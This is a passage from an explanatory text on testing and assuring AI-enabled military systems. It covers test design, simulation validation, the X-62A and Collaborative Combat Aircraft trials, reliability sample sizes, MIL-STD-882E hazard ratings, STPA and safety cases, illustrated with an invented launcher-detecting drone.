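This approach needs many more runs as the number of factors grows. Suppose ten factors matter: ground, light, height, camera angle, weather, camouflage, decoys, launcher movement, link quality and the number of drones. With three levels each, they have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by assuming that most failures are caused by combinations of only a few factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible settings, such as snow with dusk, so there are 405 two-way settings to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair.

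A set of 27 runs can cover all 405 pairs of settings. Each run has a different three-digit label *abc*, in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three of the factors take their levels from *a*, *b* and *c*. The other seven take theirs from the remainders when suitable sums, such as *a* + *b* or *a* + 2*c*, are divided by three. Each pair of settings then appears in exactly three runs. Computer searches can find smaller sets, of about 15 runs, that cover every pair at least once.

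The 27 runs miss nearly 400 of the 3,240 three-way settings, so a failure that needs snow, dusk and a net together might never appear. Covering a setting also doesn't establish how well the system performs in it. A detector that fails one time in five in snow at dusk has about an even chance of succeeding on all three runs that combine those conditions. Testers have to calculate separately how many repetitions a claim needs. No test design can cover a factor that the testers forgot to list.

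Differential testing compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault, so nobody has to label the data. Testers could run a year of drone video through the original detector and the compressed one, then examine only the frames on which the two differ, but they would not find launchers that both versions miss. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* describes a refinement for neural networks called DeepXplore, which also tries to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, much as software testers try to run every line of code. This requires access to the model's internals.

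Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, such as half a video frame, a latitude of 95 degrees or the same message a thousand times. It is good at finding crashes and missing checks, but it reveals little about recall because real valleys don't look like random noise. A related tool, DeepTest, makes realistic changes to genuine images, such as altering their brightness or rotating them, and searches for combinations that cause the model to make errors. Darkening an image of a launcher slightly doesn't change the correct label, so testers don't have to label the image again.

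### Joining simulation to real equipment

A live-virtual-constructive simulation combines real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces in a single test. For example, the real drone might fly over an empty range (live) while an officer works at a simulated command post (virtual) and a computer generates launchers, lorries and their crews (constructive). The Department of Defense manual calls for testers to use such setups to explore failures safely and to cover rare or dangerous conditions.

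Readers of the results need to know where the simulated launcher entered the system, because this determines whether the test provides evidence about detection. If software draws the launcher into the camera's video, the detector still has to find it, although in a partly artificial picture. If software inserts a finished detection into the command system, the test bypasses the detector and is useful only for evaluating what happens after detection.

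To validate a simulation, testers compare its predictions with live results under the same conditions. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the simulated drone first detects launchers at an average of 3 kilometres, almost always between 2.6 and 3.4, while the real drone also averages 3 kilometres but ranges from 1 to 5. The averages match, but the simulation doesn't reproduce the passes on which the real drone detects the launcher far too late.

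Testers need live data from several parts of the envelope, and they should set some of it aside before engineers adjust the simulation. If engineers adjust the simulation until it reproduces 20 flights, its agreement with those same flights proves very little. The same problem arises when a developer chooses the best of 20 detectors. The Department of Defense also recommends that the government own the simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals, and that the simulators run the system's actual software where practical. Under the manual, testers must track the simulation's hardware and software versions so they can tell whether a change in the score came from the simulator or the drone.

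Results from even a validated simulation should not outweigh live tests merely because there are more of them. If the drone finds 900 of 1,000 simulated launchers but only 12 of 20 real ones, pooling all 1,020 results gives 89%, and the live flights have almost no effect. Counting each simulated run as a hundredth of a live one gives 21 out of 30, or 70%. Freeman and colleagues worked on combining simulation with contractor, developmental and operational tests using Bayesian methods, which update an earlier estimate as new data arrive. These methods make the weighting explicit, but somebody still has to justify the weight, and a gap as large as the one between 90% and 60% is a reason to repair the simulation before combining the results.

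### The X-62A: from simulator to fighter

Air Combat Evolution, an AI programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019, went through much of this sequence in public. Its test problem was dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, explains that pilots must master dogfighting before they move on to more complicated missions.

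DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to reduce the risk of later flights. Eight finalists entered software agents, which ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning, in a simulation based on the flight dynamics of the F-16. In August 2020 the winning agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the AI won all five fights, but the agents had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The human had trained under those rules for years, so the result was weak evidence of how a fight between real aircraft would go.

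The real aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned an intermediate phase with smaller aircraft but skipped it. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that this saved at least a year. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the test pilot Search, describes how the agents still went through simulation with software alone and then with hardware in the loop before they flew.

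In December 2022, AI agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory controlled the X-62A on several flights over several days. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was aboard. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe the differences in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge how good the simulation was. Researchers also flew test pilots in L-29 jet trainers and recorded their physical responses with sensors, to learn whether the pilots trusted an AI agent to fight while they managed the wider battle.

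In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

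Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme made 21 test flights and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The two pilots aboard also switched between agents, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software in flight. This is an impressive pace of development, but it means that the flights tested a succession of different systems and can't establish the reliability of any one of them.

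Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the AI won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat. The flights are much better evidence for that claim than for any claim about fighting ability.

Search lists several limits of the X-62A tests. The agent didn't have to find its opponent with radar or cameras, because the opponent sent it the data it needed. These data comprised fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors may produce megabits per second, with false warnings, dropouts and ambiguous ranges. The tests also included no contested environment, no uncooperative adversary and no missions beyond air-to-air combat. They cost tens of millions of dollars and involved hundreds of specialists, which would be hard to repeat for every new uncrewed aircraft. Search describes a plan to address the sensor gap by using F-16s in their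 operational configuration as test aircraft, in a programme called VENOM.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*) also used the X-62A to test a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that overrides unsafe commands during use. Their monitor blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The same mechanism is meant to supervise AI, but these flights are only indirect evidence for that use, because a human was flying throughout and an AI agent might produce sequences of commands that no pilot would think to try.

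Agents like these also fit poorly into the four-dataset scheme. At least one AlphaDogfight team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and the Department of Defense manual does not yet apply to that method. There are no labelled images to withhold, so the nearest equivalent might be a set of opponents and starting positions that the developers have never seen.

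### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force is now testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in October 2025, and the company emphasised the aircraft's semi-autonomous piloting from the first flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

Testers added the weapon in steps. By February 2026 the YFQ-44A was carrying an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force begins AIM-120 beyond visual range missile integration* reports that such flights check the structure, the aerodynamics and the interfaces between systems before any live firing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, later evaluations checked the data link between the aircraft and the missile, and whether the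 aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely in a simulated environment.

In mid-2026 the YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 at a "digital target" over the Mojave Desert. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* quotes an account in which Anduril's software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. Because the target existed only as data, the shot tested the steps from the order to the launch but not the search for a real enemy aircraft. Current policy keeps the operator in that role. Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Fired AMRAAM In Recent Test In Mojave Desert* quotes the Air Force as saying that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons".

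Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, also against a digital target. It launched its missile from an internal bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. One successful shot from each aircraft shows that the sequence can work but doesn't establish how often it will.

Tests with crewed aircraft have moved more slowly. In September 2026 the YFQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, but *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that teaming trials were still to come. A teaming trial has to show that the pilot and the drone can accomplish something together, beyond the safe sharing of airspace that formation flying shows. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported a demonstration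 in which the Air Force controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight.

The next step up is the large exercise. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported plans to include the drones in Emerald Flag to test how they work with crewed aircraft, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* has since described four of them in their largest evaluations to date. The Air Force ordered both designs into production without waiting for these results, and had already done so when Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported the November shot. Overlapping testing with production gets aircraft to units sooner, but if the exercises expose a hardware fault, the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already built.

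## How many trials does a reliability claim need?

Reliability is the probability that a system succeeds over a stated mission and a stated mix of conditions. "The drone is 99% reliable" means little until someone defines the mission (say, one pass over a launcher, with a correct report to the officer within two minutes) and the mix (say, 60% desert, 30% farmland and 10% snow). A given probability of success is much harder to achieve over a longer mission. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016), a briefing on military test statistics, gives a requirement that the core systems of the US Navy's Littoral Combat Ship have a 0.80 probability of completing a 30-day mission without a failure. At a constant failure rate, that requires a 99.3% probability of getting through each day without a failure.

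Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those expected. If 1% of a drone's passes are in snow and it fails on all of them, it can still be 99% reliable, but it is not robust to snow. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile, and for some systems beyond them. Such trials help expose weaknesses, but testers should not count them toward a reliability claim because they over-represent the hardest conditions.

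### Trials without a failure

If the drone's true reliability is *R* and its trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A drone with 90% reliability has a 35% chance of succeeding on ten passes in a row, so ten clean passes are weak evidence that the drone's reliability is above 90%.

Testers commonly ask for a run long enough that a system no better than the required *R* would complete it at most 5% of the time. Setting *R*ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

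n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. The same reasoning gives the size of a test that allows one failure, where the chances of no failures and of exactly one must together be at most 5%.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

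Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials. To demonstrate the Littoral Combat Ship's 80% reliability, a test with no failures would need 14 missions of 30 days each, or 420 days at sea.

Good systems also often fail the no-failure test. A drone with a true reliability of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one with 99.9% has a 74% chance. A contractor who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs either a system far more reliable than required or a larger test that allows some failures.

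When each trial destroys the item, as with a missile, the number in stock matters too. *Sample sizes for confidence limits for reliability*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, examined this for a shrinking stockpile of nuclear weapons and found that one of the laboratory's techniques underestimated the sample needed from a small population. The correct calculation accounts for the fact that the same weapon can't be drawn twice. With 100 missiles in stock, 25 successful firings are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of the original 100 were defective. A small stock reduces the number of trials needed to find manufacturing defects, which differ from missile to missile, but not a fault in the AI component, which is present in every copy.

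### When a trial fails

If the drone fails once in 299 passes, the result supports a reliability of about 98.4% instead of 99%. The table's rule allowing one failure in 473 passes holds only if the testers chose it beforehand. If a team plans for 299 passes and adds 174 more when it sees one failure, a 99% reliable drone gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Extending the test after every failure raises that probability further.

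In practice, the developers often fix the fault and produce a new version, so the earlier successes came from a slightly different system.

The kind of failure can matter as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify from limited earlier knowledge and a log of successes and failures. Whether the log distinguished the two types of failure made no difference until a failure occurred. In one case, an assessor who took account of the type of a single failure then needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who ignored it. If the earlier evidence could not rule out that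 a good monitor never makes one of the two errors, no number of successes was enough.

These are worst cases, and a less sceptical assessor would recover sooner. They are still a good reason to record more than "mission failed". For the drone, testers would want to know whether it missed a launcher or mistook a lorry for one.

### Repeated runs

A ten-second pass at 30 frames a second produces 300 frames, but they are too alike to count as more than one trial. Replaying a stored video through a detector that always gives the same output for the same input adds no evidence.

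Whole passes can also resemble one another. Suppose the team flies 300 passes in 30 groups of ten, with each group over one site on one afternoon, and sees no failures. The within-group correlation measures how alike the results in a group are, from 0 for independent passes to 1 if all ten always succeed or fail together. With groups of *m* passes and a correlation of *ρ*, statisticians approximate the equivalent number of independent trials as

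effective sample = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 passes are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. Solving *R*⁸¹ = 0.05 gives a supported reliability of about 96.4%, compared with 99% for 300 independent passes, so the permitted failure rate is more than three times as high.

The 96.4% figure is approximate because the divisor comes from the variance of an average, and the no-failure rule depends on more than the variance. The exact answer depends on how failures cluster. A common model, in which each group's failure rate comes from a beta distribution, gives about 97.7% for the same correlation, so 96.4% is cautious. A bigger difficulty is estimating the correlation, taken here as 0.3. If none of the passes failed, they give no information about whether failures cluster, so the testers have to take the correlation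 from earlier tests or assume it.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of passes over the same 30 sites would give only as much information as 100 independent trials. Adding sites helps more than adding passes, although moving the launcher and crew each time may cost more than the flying.

When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether the trials were independent, worst-case confidence rose at first as failure-free trials accumulated, then fell, eventually towards zero. A very long run of successes can result from a long period of easy conditions as well as from a good system.

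### The mix of conditions

A success rate estimates reliability in use only if the trials match the expected mix of conditions or analysts reweight the results afterwards. The 27-run set that covered every pair of settings doesn't match that mix, because it tests rare and common conditions equally often. In the invented results below, the team flew mostly in the desert but expects to fight mostly in snow.

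| Condition | Share of expected missions | Successes / passes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert by day | 20% | 196 / 200 | 98% | 95–99% |
| Farmland at dusk | 30% | 72 / 80 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Snow | 50% | 12 / 20 | 60% | 39–78% |

The drone succeeded on 280 of 300 passes, or 93%. Weighted by expected use, its reliability is 0.2 × 98% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or about 77%. Neither average would warn a commander in the snow that the drone fails on roughly two passes in five, so a useful report gives the rows as well as the total. The intervals matter because 20 passes in snow are compatible with anything from a drone that usually fails to one that succeeds on more than three passes in four. (They assume independent passes, and correlation would widen them.)

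The rows also help in planning the next test. The 77% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the snow. If the team had divided the same 300 passes into about 23 in the desert, 74 over farmland and 203 in snow, the uncertainty would have been about 4 points.

Reporting reliability by condition requires more trials. To show 99% reliability separately in each of three conditions, the team needs 299 trials without a failure in each, or 897 in all. Testers also can't report on a condition they haven't thought to separate. In the drone-video example in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a map of the detector's mistakes showed that most were near the edges of the picture. A table sorted by terrain and light would not have shown this. The Department of Defense manual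 on operational testing suggests measuring how closely a test dataset represents the operational environment, including whether the data contains the combinations of features found in that environment. But this check assumes that someone can forecast the environment, which is harder in a war than on a road network.

### Driving to safety

In the best-known statement of the problem, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, the no-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

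That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the rate to within 20%, and the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer than human drivers if they really were 20% safer.

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
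| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

If the cars had only 5% fewer deaths per mile, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. They recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

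Using a large fleet to accumulate the required miles exposes the public to the risk before the cars' reliability is known. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Derek Jones's calculation that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use at all. Armed forces face much the same choice when they buy a large fleet of drones and plan to learn its failure rate from operations.

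Another engineer read the graph as requiring about a million miles for crashes. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles would also have to come "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles, so a million miles on sunny suburban roads would not qualify.

Strigini also accepted that it is normally wrong to assume that the car and its use stay the same. The calculation is still informative, because a claim that fails under such favourable assumptions has little chance under real conditions. It matters most for rare and terrible errors. A force that wanted to show by flight trials alone that its drone directs a strike at civilians in fewer than one in a million missions would need about three million missions without such an error.

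### Ways to need fewer live trials

Testers can give simulated trials partial credit. If each simulated pass counts as a hundredth of a live one, as before, 10,000 simulated passes replace 100 live ones, and the requirement for 99% reliability falls from 299 live passes to 199. Testers can also use simulation to concentrate on rare conditions. If snow at dusk occurs on one mission in 100, they can put it in half the simulated runs to learn far more about it, then give those runs less weight when estimating overall reliability.

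The objection is that all the simulated runs share one simulator, so if it renders snow poorly, it does so in all 10,000. Suppose these shared errors produce a correlation of 0.05 between any two runs. By the formula for grouped passes, the 10,000 runs are then equivalent to about 20 independent trials, and adding more runs would not raise that number above 20.

Sequential testing saves trials by letting the team stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Contractors use such tests to meet military reliability specifications, according to the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a drone with 99% reliability from one with 90%, with about a 5% risk of error in either direction. Each success is 1.1 times as likely for the better drone (0.99 / 0.90), and each failure is ten times as likely for the worse one. The team multiplies these ratios as results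 arrive and stops when the product reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. With no failures, it accepts the drone after 31 trials. One failure adds about 24 more, and the team rejects the drone if a second failure occurs within the first 19 trials. A fixed-size test with similar risks would take 61 trials and allow two failures.

The team has to set the stopping rule in advance, for the same reason that it can't extend a failed test. Early stopping also reduces coverage. If the first 31 passes are all over desert, the team accepts a drone that it has never flown in snow. Mixing the conditions from the start avoids this, but it may mean moving the whole test between ranges. Stopping early can also save little if the programme has already paid for the range.

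Bayesian methods let earlier evidence count towards the claim. Suppose design checks and component tests make the team 90% sure that the drone's reliability is at least 99.9%, and the team wants to be 95% sure that it is at least 99%. The most sceptical assumption consistent with this is that the drone is either exactly 99.9% reliable or just under 99%. The odds in favour of 99.9% begin at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.999 / 0.99, so 83 successes without a failure are enough, compared with 299 under the classical rule. If the team had been only 10% sure at the start, it would need 569.

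*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor who is 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million. The method can also use evidence from one place to assess safety in another. After 69 million miles without a death in one city, an assessor who is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles there, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

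The weakness of this approach is that the result depends mostly on the prior belief. A team that should have been only 50% sure at the start would end up 68% sure after the same 83 passes, not 95%. The people who supply the prior may also have an interest in a short test. Zhao and colleagues reduce part of the problem by using the most pessimistic assumption that fits the stated belief, as in the drone example, but they can't make the belief itself correct. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the original engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive. Strigini, who co-wrote the paper, concedes that confidence after a period of safe operation "depends heavily" on the confidence people could justify before it.

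The last option is to claim less. Showing 90% reliability takes 29 clean passes, which may be enough for a drone that only suggests where an officer should look. Lowering the confidence level also reduces the number of passes needed, and Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, 69 clean passes are enough to show 99% reliability, but a drone that falls just short of the requirement will pass about half the time.

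A force can instead narrow the conditions that the claim covers. If it clears the drone only for daytime use in the desert, the team can make all its test passes in those conditions and none in snow. But the unit may need to find launchers when it snows, and the enemy has good reason to move them then. The narrower claim protects the unit only if the unit's procedures or the drone's software keep the drone out of untested conditions.

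## How is a system with AI in it shown to be safe?

A drone that never takes off is unreliable but safe, and a system that meets its specification can still cause harm. Suppose the specification allows two minutes for a report to reach the officer. The drone films a launcher at a crossroads, the detector labels it correctly, and the report arrives after 100 seconds. The launcher drove off at 40 kilometres an hour as soon as the drone had passed, so it is now more than a kilometre away. The map doesn't show the report's age, and the officer orders a strike on the crossroads, where a bus has just stopped. No component failed, and a reliability test would have counted the drone's pass as a success.

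The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real accident in which a Navy pilot, during a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Engineers had designed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, and apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The handbook attributes such accidents to flaws in the design of the whole system, which engineers can't find by analysing each part separately.

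### Hazard, severity and probability

US programmes look for such dangers with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the military standard for system safety. The current edition includes Change 1, issued in September 2023. A supplement to Air Force safety rules, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still applied the standard in May 2026. A working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), and a revision may follow.

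The analysis starts from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap (unintended death, injury or damage). For the drone, one hazard is that the map shows a launcher where there is none, and the mishap is a strike that kills whoever is there. Separating hazards from mishaps is useful because engineers can control the map but not who stops at the crossroads.

The team then rates how severe the mishap could be. A single death, or a loss of $10 million or more, makes it Catastrophic. Critical covers permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and losses. Severity and probability together give the risk level.

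| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to occur sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
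| Improbable (generally below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that can kill never rates below Medium unless the team eliminates it. Fleet size matters too, because a mishap that is Remote for one drone can reasonably be expected to happen somewhere in a large fleet.

The standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk from most to least effective. For the out-of-date symbol, they might be:

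1. **Eliminate the hazard by design.** The drone keeps each launcher in view, and the map shows only live tracks.
2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** A faster link cuts the delay from 100 seconds to five.
3. **Add an engineered feature.** The command software refuses a strike order on a position more than ten seconds old.
4. **Add a warning.** The symbol changes colour as the report ages.
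5. **Rely on procedures and training.** Officers learn to check the time of each report.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the last of these alone, so a contractor can't simply promise that the officer will check. Once the team has verified its measures, a designated authority has to accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that Change 1 explicitly covered civilians by adding a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. One example in the Pentagon plan behind the change is a pre-planned way to abort a weapon after launch, which could have saved the people on the bus. Hales lists no change to the severity or probability tables.

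### How much control the software has

Unlike a hydraulic pump, a new program has no failure history, and the standard calls estimating the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". The standard therefore uses the software's degree of control instead of probability. The table shows the work required when the possible mishap is Catastrophic.

| Category | What the software does | Required work |
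|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of anything else stepping in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act; or displays information that an operator must act on at once | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that somebody else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without analysis of the code |
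| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

The drone's detector seems to belong in category 2 or even 1, though a contractor would probably put it in category 3 because an officer has to complete the command. Category 3 assumes several independent safeguards. The officer is only one, and not a very independent one, because they have ten seconds to judge the same picture as the detector.

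The required work is also poorly suited to learned models, because analysts can read the code around the detector but not its learned parameters. If a programme doesn't complete the work for the strictest level, it has to record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must either fund the work or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. This makes the missing evidence visible, but if programmes rated every learned model High, the rating would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones.

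### Unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for harmful commands instead of broken parts. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

In the model of control for the drone, the officer is at the top. The officer commands the drone and a strike aircraft, and learns what is happening from the map. Each controller, human or software, acts on a picture of the thing it controls. The officer's picture might be "the launcher is at the crossroads", and it can be wrong even if everything on the map was once true.

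The team then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these for the drone, following the four types used in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022).

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Provided in the wrong context | The officer orders a strike after the launcher has left |
| Not provided when needed | The officer doesn't abort the strike when a bus arrives |
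| Too early or too late | The officer orders the strike before a second drone has confirmed the target |
| Too short or too long | The drone stops following the launcher before the missile lands |

A full description has five parts, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024): the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard that results. The useful requirements tend to come from the context. For example, the last row of the table shows a gap in the ten-second rule. The position may be recent when the officer gives the order, but if the missile flies for a minute, the launcher can move nearly 700 metres before impact, so the drone has to keep watching the launcher and somebody needs a way to abort.

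Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so they are not neutral. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses STPA too but calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, so a programme still has to judge which risks to accept. STPA works well alongside the military standard, supplying hazards for its risk table.

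Analysts can apply STPA before anyone has built the system. Hobbs and colleagues used it to derive safety requirements for a proposed flight test in which a neural network would steer an uncrewed wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. Their analysis covered the ground station, the lead aircraft and the parts inside the wingman, including a run-time monitor meant to override the network.

### A safety case for one hazard

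An assurance case joins these analyses to the test results. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written largely at the Pentagon's AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose one overall claim for every system, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. They argue that a system can pass separate safety, security and performance reviews and still pose dangers that none of them covers.

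The most detailed public method for the machine-learning part is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. Engineers decide which safety requirements the component must meet, translate them into measurable requirements for the model, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the system. In the second stage, for example, "don't endanger lorry drivers" might become "label no more than one lorry in 1,000 as a launcher, in daylight, from 1,000 to 3,000 metres".

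Take the hazard that the map shows a launcher where there is none, and suppose the force will tolerate at most one wrongful strike order for every 100,000 lorries filmed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels at most 1 lorry in 1,000 as a launcher | No errors on 2,995 lorries in the independent test dataset | Few of those lorries looked like launchers |
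| The test data represent the operating envelope | Counts of lorries by terrain, light and height | A kind of vehicle that nobody listed |
| The model behaves on the drone as it did in the test | The same images, run through the drone's processor | Dirt on the lens, or a newer software version |
| Officers reject at least 99 of every 100 false launchers | 299 false launchers in exercises, with no strike orders | Fatigue, haste or trust in the detector |
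| The map shows no position more than ten seconds old as current | Tests with deliberately delayed messages | Clocks that disagree |

According to the argument, a lorry leads to a wrongful order only if the detector mislabels it and the officer accepts the label, so the probability is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The last claim covers the separate danger that a real launcher has moved.

The claim about the officers is the weakest part of the argument. Testers can run thousands of lorry images through the detector overnight, but showing officers 299 false launchers under realistic pressure would take many exercises. Testers also have to use lorries that fool the detector. These probably look the most like launchers, so they will fool officers more often than ordinary lorries would. If officers reject only 90 in 100, the rate of wrongful orders rises tenfold even though the detector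 still meets its requirement.

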